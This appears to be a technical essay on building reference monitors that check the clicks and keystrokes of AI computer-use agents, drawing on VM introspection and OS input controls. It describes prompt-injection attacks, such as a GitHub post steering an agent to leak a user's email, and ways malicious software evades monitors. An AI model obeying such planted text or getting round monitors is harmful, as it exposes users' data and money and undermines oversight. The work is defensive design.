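# Complete mediation for AI agents that act through screens and keystrokes

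## What complete mediation requires, and what a screen-operating agent does

Complete mediation is the computer security principle that a system must check every access to a protected resource, with no way to bypass the check. The component that does the checking is called a reference monitor. Operating systems still rely on both ideas, which date from the 1970s, when engineers were trying to let many people share one computer without letting one person's program reach another person's files.

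A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its interface, much as a person would, by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. A browser agent is one confined to a web browser. Computer-use agents can work in programs that were never designed for automation. This is most of their appeal, but it also makes them hard to supervise, because a click carries no description of what it will do. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for restricting browser agents, points out that the same click may open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer at that moment. The designer of a reference monitor for such an agent has to work out what the monitor can observe at each point between the click and its lasting result, what it can still stop there, and which other components it has to trust.

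### The three requirements

The reference monitor comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported an expert panel's conclusions to the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, but had no system that could isolate them from one another. The panel worried most about a "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who writes programs to seize control of the machine. Locked doors and protected telephone lines don't stop such a person, so whatever controls the running programs has to provide the defence.

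Anderson proposed checking every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of the references its user may make. The list amounts to a table with a row for each subject (a user or a program) and a column for each object (a file, a device or another program). Each cell holds the operations that the subject may perform on the object, such as reading or writing.

A mechanism that enforces the table has to meet three requirements:

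- It must be tamper proof. If an attacker can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and the analysis must be complete. Otherwise nobody can know that the mechanism works correctly in every case.

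Anderson showed how a real system, the HIS 635 mainframe, failed all three. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the mechanism would not have solved the problem, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis. Nor was the system tamperproof, since several teams had already broken in. The example shows that extending a monitor until nothing escapes it tends to make it too big to verify, a problem that returns with agents. The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold, and security engineers try to keep it small.

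Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed complete mediation among eight design principles and defined it as follows: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They concluded that the check has to work during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal running, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also said designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

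Complete mediation is easy when a program opens a file. On a Unix system, the program calls the operating system's "open" function with a file path and the operations it is requesting. The operating system already has a record of which program made the call and for which user. The monitor therefore has the subject, object and operation it needs to look up one cell of the table. It can apply a rule that the payroll program may read the salary file but not change it, without any interpretation.

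A path is only a name, which the operating system has to follow through directories and links to reach a file. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating system security, explains that a check at the entry to a system call is often insufficient because another program can rename something between the check and the opening, so that the approved name leads to a different file. This is a TOCTOU (time of check to time of use) fault, in which the state changes after the check and before the action that relies on it. The security framework in Linux therefore checks each directory, link and file deeper inside the operating system, after the system has found the object itself.

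Saltzer and Schroeder left rules that depend on the content of data mostly to other researchers. For example, a manager might want to let a clerk see every salary under $15,000 and no others. A table of users and files can't express this rule, because whether the clerk may read a record depends on a number inside it. They suggested giving the data its own guardian program, which alone would have direct access and could apply any rule its author wrote. A spending limit for an agent is the same kind of rule as the salary limit.

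### One turn of the agent

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, describes how the company's model Claude operates a desktop. The developer's application sends the model a task and a list of available actions. The model typically begins by requesting a screenshot, which the application captures and returns. The model reasons about the image and the task, then replies with an action, such as a left click at the coordinates 512, 742, measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. The application performs the click, captures the screen again and sends the new image back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting an action. OpenAI's developer guides and Google's *Computer use* describe essentially the same loop.

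Each click, key press, scroll or drag that reaches the operating system is an input event. Anthropic's toolset has 17 actions, none of which is specific to emails, files or purchases. Keystrokes carry even less information about their target than clicks do. The typing action enters text at "the current keyboard focus", and a press of the Return key has no coordinates, though it can submit a payment form just as a click can.

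The loop also doesn't always advance one event at a time. Claude can return a click, some typing and a screenshot request together. Because such a batch can carry out a multistep action within a single turn, Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to place that check before each action in the batch. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write a short program to operate the mouse and keyboard. One reply can then contain loops and conditions, so a monitor that reads only the reply has to predict which clicks the program will make.

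What an event does depends on the interface state, meaning everything that determines the outcome: the open windows, the keyboard focus, the contents of the page, any dialog waiting for an answer, and data the application holds but doesn't display. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) models the loop by making the next state a function of the current state and the action, and treating the screenshot as an observation of that next state. The screenshot never shows the whole state. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that relevant state may be hidden, arrive late or already be out of date, even when the agent receives the page's internal structure along with the screenshot. Windows change by themselves, and a permission prompt can appear after the agent has settled on its plan.

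The agent also reads text that strangers wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in content the agent will read so that the agent follows them. The attack works because the user's task and the contents of the screen both reach the model as input, and the model does not reliably tell the user's instructions from those on the screen. Meng and colleagues analyse a real case against Operator, an OpenAI agent. A user asks the agent to investigate an issue in a public software project on GitHub, where anyone may post. The attacker's post tells the agent to look up the user's private email address on Hacker News, a discussion site where the user is logged in, and to send it to a site the attacker controls. The attacker needs no stolen password or software flaw, because the agent already acts with the user's logins. Anthropic trains its models to resist such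 text and scans screenshots for it, but still warns that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands it finds in content. In June, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security company LayerX had got past the guardrails of several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet. A month later, Constantin (2026) counted in *AI agent security* four research teams that had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

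The monitor therefore has to treat the agent much as Anderson's panel treated the malicious user, as a party with legitimate access and unreliable intentions. It has to check each action itself rather than rely on the agent's account of it. Google's recent models return a stated reason with each click, which may help a developer find errors, but an attacker who has steered the model has probably steered the reason too.

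### Two meanings of "complete"

Complete mediation could mean that every input event passes through a check. This is fairly easy to arrange for a computer-use agent. In Anthropic's design, the model acts on the desktop only through calls that the developer's application carries out, so the developer can put the check in that code. If the model writes programs instead, the check has to be where the isolated machine receives its mouse and keyboard input, which is still a single channel. The check fails to cover every input only if the agent can reach the machine some other way.

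Complete mediation could also mean that every effect passes through a check that identifies it. An effect is the lasting change or disclosure that an action causes, such as an order placed, a file deleted or an address sent to a stranger. Anderson and the operating system designers had this meaning in mind. For a file, the two meanings are nearly the same, because the call that opens the file also describes the access. For an agent they differ, because a monitor can inspect every click without detecting that one of them deleted a mailbox.

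Meng and colleagues encountered the difference when they tried the obvious defence against the GitHub attack, forbidding the agent to navigate to Hacker News. In preliminary experiments with Browser Use, a browser agent, the agent still reached the site through ordinary actions, by searching for it on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result. An agent that also has a command line or a programming interface has more ways to reach the same result, which is why Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, argue that a check at one entry point does not solve the problem, even if that check is sound.

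Let s be the interface state when an event e arrives, and let f(s, e) be the effect that follows. A policy divides effects into permitted and forbidden ones. The monitor receives e but only a partial view of the state, o(s), which might be a screenshot, the text of a page or nothing.

The monitor can always decide correctly about e only if, whenever two possible states s₁ and s₂ give it the same view (o(s₁) = o(s₂)), the effects f(s₁, e) and f(s₂, e) are either both permitted or both forbidden.

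If two states look the same to the monitor, but the event has a permitted effect in one and a forbidden effect in the other, the monitor has no basis for treating them differently. Allowing the event in both states admits a forbidden effect, while blocking it in both refuses a legitimate one. Choosing at random can still produce either error. A more intelligent monitor would have the same problem, because its input would still lack the fact needed to decide. Conversely, if the condition holds, a correct rule exists, which assigns each view the verdict that all its states share. Computing that rule may still be hard. For example, a monitor can misread a price in a screenshot even when the price is visible.

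The semantic gap, a term from earlier work on monitoring virtual machines, is the distance between the terms of a policy ("do not delete my email") and the lower-level events a monitor can observe ("left click at 512, 742"). The condition can be used to tell when this gap matters. Two states may lead to quite different effects without causing trouble, as long as the policy treats those effects alike. For example, to enforce a rule that forbids the agent to click anything in the banking window, the monitor only has to identify which window will receive the click.

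The condition covers only states that can actually arise, so a developer can also satisfy it by limiting which states are possible. For example, a sample program in OpenAI's guide shows the model a fictional parcel pickup page and permits a left click only inside the current outline of one control, "Show pickup details". The program measures the outline again just before the click in case the page has moved. Since the developer wrote the page and blocked its network requests, a click inside that outline can do only one thing. On a website the developer doesn't control, the same check would establish where the click landed but little about what happened next.

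If 99 out of 100 look-alike states are harmless, a monitor that allows the click can expect to be right 99 per cent of the time only when the states come up by chance. An attacker who can influence the page will try to bring about the harmful one. Asking a person to decide does not solve this problem unless the person has a better view than the monitor had. Someone who approves a click after looking at the same cropped screenshot cannot tell the harmful state from the harmless ones either.

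The monitor must therefore risk either wrongly denying actions or wrongly allowing them. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured refusal as the default, because people soon notice a mistake that wrongly denies access, whereas a mistake that wrongly grants it can go unnoticed in normal use. This is good advice for file permissions, but it would leave a screen-operating agent of little use, because on most screens nearly every button has an effect that the monitor cannot fully predict.

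### A limit of $50

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a coffee maker and spend at most $50. (Meng and colleagues use a similar rule for purchases on Amazon.) The agent has reached the checkout page and is about to click "Place order". The cart total is $49 in one possible state and $51 in another. The button is in the same place in both, so the event e is identical, but the click places an order that the rule permits in the first state and forbids in the second. How the monitor can respond depends entirely on what it can observe.

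When the monitor receives **only the coordinates**, o(s) is empty and every state of the computer looks the same. The monitor cannot distinguish the two carts, or even a purchase from a click on a photograph at the same position in another window. It can only allow all clicks at that position or block them all. Meng and colleagues call such a policy nonsensical because the meaning of a position changes with the website, its state and the screen resolution.

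A monitor that receives only a small image around the pointer can recognise the words "Place order". That may be enough for rules such as "never buy anything" or "ask me before every purchase", provided that the site's buttons are labelled accurately. But the monitor cannot enforce the $50 rule, because the button looks the same for a $49 cart as for a $51 one, so it must either refuse both orders or allow both.

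A monitor that sees the whole page can read the order total. The two states look different, so the condition holds for this pair, and the monitor can allow the $49 order and block the $51 one. But the total on the page may be out of date. If the agent has just raised the quantity and the page has not yet recalculated, the monitor may read $49 while the shop is about to charge $98. Amazon disables its checkout button until the new total appears, according to Meng and colleagues, but another shop might not. The monitor also has to pick out the right number on a page that includes text written by other people. A seller who put "Order total: $12" into a product title could fool a monitor that only searched for the phrase. Interpreting any shop's checkout page also takes a large component, which makes Anderson's third requirement harder to meet, and the trusted computing base now includes the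 browser and the shop's own page code.

When the agent clicks a button that places an order, the browser sends a request to the shop's server, and a monitor can check that request instead of judging the click. The request's address identifies it as an order, whatever the screen looked like. But Meng and colleagues found that Amazon's cart total appears only in the page, so a monitor with only the request cannot determine the amount. Their system reads the total from a specified element of the checkout page and compares it with the limit when the order request appears. It stores the total in between because the browser discards the page before sending the request. If a shop's order request included the true amount, the request alone would be enough.

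Even the combined view fails if "at most $50" applies to the whole task. An agent could check out a $49 cart and then a second $49 cart. Each order passes, but the user has spent $98. The verdict on the second order depends on the first, which may not appear in the current page or request. In the notation above, the money already spent belongs to s, and the monitor's view has to include it. Meng and colleagues let a policy count matching requests, so that it can permit one checkout under $50 and no more. The counter covers only orders that pass through that monitor, so it would not include a second coffee maker bought by some other route.

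## What virtual machine monitoring found about recovering meaning from low-level events

Researchers encountered the semantic gap in the early 2000s, when they tried to protect operating systems by monitoring them from outside. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs an ordinary operating system, called the guest. The guest runs on top of a thin layer of software, the hypervisor, which allocates the real processor, memory and devices. Programs inside a guest normally cannot reach the hypervisor, so it is an attractive place to put a monitor.

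In 2001 Peter Chen and Brian Noble proposed moving almost all software into virtual machines so that security services could run underneath. An intruder who takes over an ordinary operating system can switch off its logging. If the logging runs in the hypervisor, the intruder can replace the entire guest operating system and still not reach the log. A hypervisor also comes closer than an operating system to meeting Anderson's demand for a mechanism small enough to analyse. In *SoK*, a 2014 survey of the field, Jain, Baig and colleagues counted half a million lines of code in the Xen hypervisor and 12 million in the Linux kernel. Between 2006 and early 2014, researchers documented 24 vulnerabilities in Xen and 903 in Linux.

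Chen and Noble also described the drawback, which they called the semantic gap. The hypervisor handles memory, disk blocks and network packets, while most security policies concern files, users and processes (running programs). A service that checks the integrity of a file system, for example, must know how the guest arranges files on the disk. The logging service they proposed could work without such knowledge, recording every outside input and its exact timing so that an investigator could replay the whole machine later. But an investigator who wanted to know which network connection had changed the password file would have to translate the replay back into the operating system's terms. They suspected that this might be impossible once an intruder had altered the operating system.

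### The first introspection system

*A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes a prototype called Livewire and names its approach virtual machine introspection, which means inspecting a guest from outside to analyse the software inside it. The hypervisor isolated Livewire from the guest and let it inspect the guest's memory, processor and devices, and intervene in certain operations before they completed.

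Livewire used one component to interpret the guest's memory and another to apply policies. The first, adapted from a tool for examining crashed Linux kernels, used raw memory to work out facts such as which processes were running. Garfinkel and Rosenblum wrote six policies for the second. Four ran at intervals. One of these, the "lie detector", ran the guest's ordinary commands for listing processes and compared the output with what Livewire had found in memory. A process that appeared only in memory was a sign of tampering. The other two policies ran in response to particular hardware events. One blocked writes to protected parts of the kernel, and the other kept the network card out of the mode in which it captures other machines' traffic.

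In tests against real attack programs, Livewire's periodic policies detected intrusions, but only its event-driven policies prevented any. Both preventive policies covered actions that the hypervisor handles directly, such as a write to a known address or a change to a device setting, so Livewire had almost nothing to interpret when deciding whether to block them. Garfinkel and Rosenblum describe this arrangement as a reference monitor for sensitive hardware. Policies about which programs were running, which are closer to what an administrator cares about, could only raise an alarm.

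### Listing the processes in a guest

Jain and colleagues illustrate the translation with a simple task, listing the processes in a Linux guest. Inside the guest, a user types a command and the kernel supplies the list. From outside, the monitor has only bytes and the contents of the processor's registers. The kernel keeps a record of more than 50 fields for each process, including the process's number, its name and a pointer (a stored memory address) to the next record. The monitor has to do roughly the following.

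1. Find the page tables, which convert the addresses that the kernel uses into locations in physical memory. A processor register holds their position. This is the firmest step, since the processor relies on the same tables to run the guest.
2. Find the first process record, whose address comes from the kernel's symbol table. The monitor assumes that the symbol table belongs to exactly this kernel, and that the kernel still uses the list at that address.
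3. Read the fields. If the record starts at address p and the name lies n bytes further on, the monitor reads the name at p + n. It assumes that n is right. A new kernel version or a different compiler can change the layout, and an attacker who controls the kernel can swap two fields.
4. Go to the next record. Each link in Linux holds the address of the link field in the next record. If that field lies d bytes from the start, the next record therefore begins at M[p + d] − d, where M[a] is the value stored at address a. The monitor repeats this until it arrives back at the first record. It assumes that the list contains every process. But Linux uses a separate structure to choose which process runs next, so malicious code can take its own process off the list and keep it running.
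5. Report the result, on the assumption that the records held still during the reading and describe what is really running. The kernel may have been halfway through an update. Malicious code can also run inside a legitimate process, in which case the list is accurate and shows nothing unusual.

A virtual machine monitor's view leaves out very little, whereas the monitor of the coffee maker purchase had trouble because its view was incomplete. Garfinkel and Rosenblum could say that their monitor saw all of the guest's state. Where that is true, a correct rule exists for any policy about the guest's present state, but the monitor has no dependable way to compute the rule, because the meaning of the bytes depends on kernel code that the attacker may have changed.

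A complete snapshot of a system's current state can still lack the history needed to interpret it. Jain and colleagues describe a malicious kernel module (add-on kernel code) that copies a program's data directly into the queue of outgoing network packets. At that point Linux keeps no record of which process a packet came from, so no single snapshot of memory can reliably connect the packet to its source. Similarly, a checkout page may not show that the agent has already bought one coffee maker.

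### What each method of reconstruction trusts

Process records are a small part of the problem. Jain and colleagues cite a count of 29,488 records of 231 types in a typical running Linux kernel, and that count covered only a core set for scheduling, memory management, and input and output. They grouped the methods for interpreting such records into families and listed the assumptions behind each. The table condenses their list.

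| Method | How the monitor obtains meaning | What it trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written signatures | An expert describes the layout of the kernel's records | The expert's knowledge of that kernel version, and a guest that is not actively malicious |
| Learned signatures | A program derives the layout from source code or from a clean system | A benign copy for training, the same behaviour later, and attacks that last until the next scan |
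| Code placed in the guest | An injected program asks the guest's kernel | A guest that runs the program and reports accurately |
| Reuse of a clean copy | The system's own tools, or code taken from them, read the guest's data from outside | A clean copy that behaves exactly like the monitored system |
| Protection of kernel code | The hypervisor blocks changes to the code that the other methods take for granted | A kernel that started out benign, and an administrator who can recognise safe modules |

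Hand-written signatures work, but they go out of date quickly. A new version of Linux comes out every two or three months, and each may move a field in a data structure. In *Virtuoso*, Dolan-Gavitt, Leek and colleagues (2011) mention a security company that had to spend 60 hours working out the new networking code in Windows Vista.

A program, rather than an expert, produces learned signatures. One variant changes the fields of records in a test system and notes which changes crash it. The signature includes only properties the kernel needs, so an attacker who changed them to avoid a match would also crash the machine the attack depends on. The signature may match memory that holds no such record, but it should not miss a real one. Of all the methods in the survey, this one depends least on the guest behaving correctly during monitoring, though it still needs a clean kernel for the tests.

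Code placed in the guest avoids most of the reconstruction because it can request the process list from the kernel. The hypervisor can stop an attacker from altering this code, but that doesn't help if the kernel never runs the code or returns a false list.

Virtuoso extracts the knowledge a monitor needs from the operating system's own code. A programmer writes a short program that requests information, such as the list of processes, through the system's public functions. Virtuoso runs this program several times on a clean system and records every instruction the processor executes, including those inside the kernel. It then works backwards from the output to find the instructions that contributed to it. Since one run may not take every path through the code, Virtuoso merges the recordings. It translates the result into a program that runs outside the monitored guest and reads its memory.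 Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues produced 17 such tools for Windows, Linux and Haiku, a less common system whose internals they did not know. They estimate that the method takes minutes of computation, compared with weeks of reverse engineering.

Fu and Lin (2012), in *Space Traveling across VM*, removed the need for recordings. Their system, VMST, runs a complete clean copy of Linux alongside the monitored guest. When a user runs an ordinary command in the clean copy, the copy executes its own code but reads the monitored guest's kernel data at the relevant points. Fu and Lin ran 15 common utilities this way and tried VMST on 20 versions of the Linux kernel. Only the older kernels needed adaptation, which took 53 lines of code. The average overhead was 9.3 times the normal running time.

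Fu and Lin also tested VMST on nine rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide inside the kernel. Some rootkits hide a process by diverting the kernel functions that produce the process list. VMST exposed these easily because it ran its own unaltered code. Others remove the process from the list, so the unaltered code doesn't show it either. To catch two of these rootkits, Fu and Lin had to write another tool, which compared the list with the queue of processes waiting for the processor. They found no similar way to expose kernel modules that had removed themselves from the kernel's module list. They excluded attackers who change the layout of the kernel's records from their scope. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues concede in a footnote that such changes can make Virtuoso's tools report wrong results.

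### The weak and the strong semantic gap

Jain and colleagues concluded that the field had been using "semantic gap" to name two different problems. They define the weak semantic gap as "the largely solved engineering challenge of generating VMI tools", where VMI stands for virtual machine introspection. The strong semantic gap is "the challenge of defending against an adversarial, untrusted guest OS", and they knew of no solution to it. A solution could not assume that the guest was benign while the tool was learning, and it could not rely on conclusions drawn from the guest's source code without checking them at run time.

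Every existing solution assumed that the guest was benign, even though distrust of the guest was often the stated motive for the work. The assumption is more reasonable than it sounds, because most designs assume that the kernel starts out clean and is attacked later. The hypervisor can then block changes to the kernel's code, which prevents many attacks. It can't do the same for the kernel's data, because a healthy kernel changes its data constantly.

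A guest under an attacker's control can therefore mislead the monitor even when the monitor performs its steps correctly. It can keep its real records in an unusual place and leave harmless ones where the monitor looks. It can also rearrange the fields so that the monitor reads the wrong values, or run normally during training and differently afterwards.

### Stopping a change or finding it afterwards

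The survey's other main finding is that all the systems that prevented attacks worked synchronously, interrupting the guest at a sensitive operation and deciding whether to allow it before it took effect. They did this with memory protection. The hypervisor marks a page, a small fixed-size block of memory, as read-only. When software in the guest tries to write to that page, the processor stops the write and hands control to the hypervisor, which can refuse it.

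For writes by the guest's software to that page, this is complete mediation as Anderson meant it. It is practical only where writes are rare. Kernel code seldom changes, so guarding it slows the system little. But many of the pointers that attackers often replace share a page with ordinary data, such as the size of a file, and every harmless change to that data sets off a check. This badly slowed a system called Lares. Another system, HookSafe, altered the kernel to keep the pointers in a separate read-only area. Checking every write in the guest would be far too slow, and it would still give wrong answers because some rules cover several writes at once. For example, while the kernel inserts a record into a list, the links are briefly inconsistent even if nothing is wrong.

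Systems that scan memory at intervals avoid most of this overhead, but they can only detect attacks, not prevent them. Jain and colleagues cite one whose scan took 50 milliseconds and ran every 5 seconds, which kept the overhead to 1 per cent. If an attack alters a record for one second and then restores it, such a system has a one in five chance of catching the change, assuming the scan falls at a random moment and reads the record instantly. More generally, a scan every T seconds catches a change lasting t seconds with probability t/T, as long as t is less than T.

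A scan is less likely to catch an attacker who can predict it and remove the evidence beforehand. Software in the guest can measure the effects of scans, such as slower memory access or clock ticks that go missing during a pause. Detection may also come too late. In 2014, the usual response was to shut down the guest and alert an administrator, which would not recall an email that an agent had already sent.

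### Introspection since 2014

Much of the later work has made introspection faster or easier to apply. *BlueGuard* (2025) notes that the major cloud providers use introspection widely, and moves it to a separate data processing unit so that the monitor no longer competes with the guests for the main processor. *Inside Out* (2026) avoids the heavy pausing of earlier tools and accounts for the locks that mark data in the middle of an update. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) uses machine learning instead of hand-written rules to interpret raw memory, starting with the memory of OpenSSH, a remote login program. All three make progress on the weak semantic gap.

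New hardware has changed which components the monitor must trust. Cloud customers can now rent confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the hypervisor. This protects the customer from a dishonest cloud company, but it prevents a monitor in the hypervisor from reading the memory. *00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) restored introspection on AMD processors by placing a monitor inside the guest, at a higher privilege level than the guest's kernel. Arm's design has no such levels, so *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) put its monitor in the trusted component that manages Arm's confidential machines.

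RealmEye removes some of the old weaknesses. It scans while the guest is paused, so software in the guest cannot change the records while RealmEye reads them. It can also choose its own scan times, which keeps a hostile hypervisor from warning malicious software in the guest. In a simulation of the Arm hardware, it found a process that the Diamorphine rootkit had hidden and the two entries the rootkit had altered in the system call table, the kernel's directory of the services it offers to programs.

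The experiment by Qu and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their statement that the correctness of these results doesn't depend on the guest's operating system. Diamorphine filters what ordinary commands display but leaves the kernel's process list intact, and RealmEye still walks that list, using field positions taken from the kernel's program file. A rootkit that took its process off the list would defeat this check, as it would have in 2014. The system call table check has a similar limit. RealmEye finds the table by its shape, which doesn't establish that the kernel is using it. Garfinkel and Rosenblum had already described attackers who switch the kernel to a second table while the monitor keeps inspecting the first. Hardware now protects the monitor better, but the strong semantic gap problem remains unsolved.

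### Applications in place of guests

For a computer-use agent, the application corresponds to the guest, and the screen or accessibility tree (the structured description of controls that an application exposes to screen readers) corresponds to the kernel's records. A monitor outside the application receives clicks and has to work out what they will do from the screen or the tree.

Kim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, trace the same kind of mismatch through other areas of security, including web applications and network protocols. They analysed 75 incidents in which an input passed a correctly working check of its form or origin and still did harm. In 59 of them, the check did not establish what the input would cause the system to do. A click is an extreme case, because almost nothing about its effect can be inferred from its form.

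The methods of reconstruction also have counterparts in interface monitoring. Meng and colleagues' system uses a hand-written signature to read Amazon's cart total from a specified element of the checkout page. A redesign of the page could break that signature, as a new kernel version can break one written for a guest's memory. A model trained to read screenshots is a learned signature, and a browser extension that runs inside the page resembles code placed in the guest. A clean copy is harder to obtain, because much of the software that decides what a click does runs on the shop's servers. The interface monitor therefore has less to inspect than the hypervisor, which can read the guest's whole memory.

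Synchronous checks slow a system down when events are frequent, but an agent clicks far less often than a kernel writes to memory, so an interface monitor can hold each click while it checks whether to allow it. However, a write to protected kernel memory is itself the change that the policy forbids, whereas a click causes such a change only after the application interprets it. The interface may also have changed since the monitor last checked it.

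The comparison is most misleading about trust. An attacker who controls a guest's kernel also controls the monitor's evidence, because the kernel maintains it. In the GitHub attack on Operator, the untrusted component is the agent, which a stranger's post misled, while GitHub's own software works as its developers intended. The attacker chose the text in one part of the page but could not change what the buttons around it do.

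A closer match would be a malicious program running on a trustworthy kernel. The program can give itself the name of a well-known system service, but it can't remove itself from the kernel's process list, so a monitor can rely on the list but not on the names in it. Similarly, in an interface, the page's address and the type of each control come from the browser or the application, while the text of a post or a product title comes from whoever wrote it. A false order total in a product title does not affect a monitor that reads only the element where the shop displays the total. If the application is trustworthy, the monitor mostly faces the weak semantic gap, provided it can tell the application's structure from the content inside it. That is harder in a screenshot, where both are pixels.

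Some applications can't be trusted in this way. An agent that follows a link may land on an attacker's page, where a button labelled "Cancel" can do anything the page's code can do. The strong semantic gap then returns, and reading the labels carefully doesn't help. The monitor can still fall back on the browser, which stands to the page roughly as the hypervisor stands to the guest. The browser keeps one site's code away from another site's data and handles the page's requests. Even when the application is trustworthy, a monitor that relies on its structure has to stop the agent from installing a browser extension or running its own code in the page, because either could alter the evidence the monitor uses.

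Jain and colleagues suggested that researchers stop insisting on an unmodified guest and have it supply evidence that the hypervisor can check, an idea they took from a system called InkTag. When a program in InkTag asks for access to a file, it also reports the request to the hypervisor. The untrusted kernel then declares which request each change to the program's memory serves, and the hypervisor checks that the change matches the request. A shop could similarly declare that a button places an order for $49, and a monitor could compare this with the order request that follows, if the request includes the amount. But InkTag relies on a trusted program to report what it asked for. An agent that has read a stranger's instructions can't be trusted to do this, so the user would have to state what should happen.

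## Controlling which program may send input and which window receives it

A monitor must identify the application that will receive a click before it can interpret the click. A desktop operating system determines which application receives each input event, and it can also block delivery. It can do this without interpreting tasks such as email or shopping, because it needs only the identities of the program that sent the event and the window about to receive it.

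### The path of an input event

When a person presses a mouse button, a driver in the operating system's kernel turns the signal into a short record and puts it in a queue. The window system, which shares the screen among programs, takes the record from the queue and chooses which window receives it. A click normally goes to the topmost window under the pointer. A key press has no position, so it goes to the window with the keyboard focus. For a click, the application then finds the control under the pointer and runs its handler, the code the programmer attached to it. This last step determines what the click does, and the window system plays no part in it.

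An agent's events join this path partway along. On Windows, a program can call the SendInput function, which adds events to the same stream as the real mouse and keyboard. On Linux, a program with access to a kernel facility called uinput can create a virtual mouse, which the window system treats much like any other. If the agent's desktop is a virtual machine, the developer's code can operate the simulated mouse from outside. A check on one of these routes doesn't cover the others. To be able to stop any event, a monitor must come after the point where the routes meet, or the developer must close the routes it can't monitor.

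The receiving window can change while a program is still preparing its input. Google's help page *Use the Gemini app on Mac* describes a voice feature called Speak to Window. If a user starts a request in one window and switches to another, Gemini acts in whichever window is active when its response is ready.

### What one program can do to another's windows

X11, which dates from 1987, was the standard window system on Linux for decades. Most desktops check only whether a program may connect to the X11 server. Once connected, the program can read other programs' windows, record the keys typed into them and send them input. One way of sending input marks the event as artificial, and some programs, including the terminal xterm, ignore marked events by default. XTEST, an extension meant for automated testing, sends events without that mark. An agent on an ordinary X11 desktop therefore needs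 no permission beyond that connection to control every window, and a monitor inside the agent's software can't stop another program from doing the same.

Wayland, the successor to X11, puts the compositor, the component that combines all the windows into one picture, in control of input. A program receives input only for its own windows. The core protocol has no request for reading another program's window or clicking in it, so an automation tool has to use a portal, a service that asks the user for permission. The tool opens a session with the remote desktop portal and requests access to a keyboard, pointer or touchscreen. If the user agrees, the tool sends its events through the session and the compositor delivers them.

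This arrangement suits a reference monitor well because the compositor knows which events came from the session and can end it at any time. However, the user grants access to input devices without limiting which windows they can reach, so an agent with a pointer and a keyboard can use them in the banking window as freely as in the text editor. Some compositors also let programs create virtual keyboards and pointers without asking, and a program with access to uinput bypasses the portal.

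Windows once let any program on a desktop send messages to any other program's windows. In 2002 a security researcher published the "shatter attack", in which an ordinary program took over a more privileged one by sending messages to its window. Microsoft responded in Windows Vista with User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI). Windows gives each process an integrity level, and UIPI lets a process send input only to windows at its own level or a lower one. Ordinary programs run at the medium level, and programs the user starts as an administrator run at the high level. Assistive tools such as screen readers can cross levels if their makers sign them and the user installs them in a protected folder.

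UIPI stops an agent at the medium level from sending input to an administrator's tools. It doesn't separate the email program, the browser and the accounting software from one another, since they normally run at the medium level too. When UIPI blocks input, SendInput doesn't report that UIPI was the cause, so the agent may have to infer from the next screenshot that nothing happened.

### The Mac's permissions

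When an app first tries to control other apps on a Mac, the system shows an alert, and the user must then grant access in the privacy settings, according to Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*. Apple designed this permission for assistive technology, but automation tools also rely on it. The right to send artificial events is separate. In the Apple developer forum thread *AppSettings DDM is not working as expected to enable the accessibility permission*, a developer reports that a management setting in macOS 27 granted Accessibility but not "PostEvent" access, and the Mac then asked for permission again.

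Apple's *Allow apps to automate and control other apps* describes another permission, which lets apps use one another's services, such as using Reminders to set up a reminder. These commands name an operation, so they give a monitor far more information than a click at a pair of coordinates.

In macOS 27.2, a single switch called "Device Control and Data Access" let an app send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). On 16 November 2026, Apple released a test version of macOS 27.3 that replaces this switch with two settings, Accessibility for assistive technology and System & App Protection Override for automation tools. The user can limit the override to chosen applications, such as Mail but not Messages.

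Apple does not seem to have separated acting from reading, although the old name might suggest that it has. Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, a Mac developer's account of the new settings, expected this separation but found that the Accessibility page still describes apps that can "control apps as if they were you". The useful change is the choice of target applications. It gives the Mac something close to Anderson's table of subjects and objects, with the agent as the subject and each application as an object, but with only one operation, "control".

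The user can still override the protections for every application at once, after confirming a long series of warnings. Users can also make an app ask each time it needs access, and a blue indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another under the new setting. Tsai quotes a report that a Terminal command hides the indicator. More importantly for existing agents, permissions that users granted earlier stay in effect, according to an Apple notice reproduced in Tsai (2026), *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, so upgrading doesn't narrow the access an agent already has.

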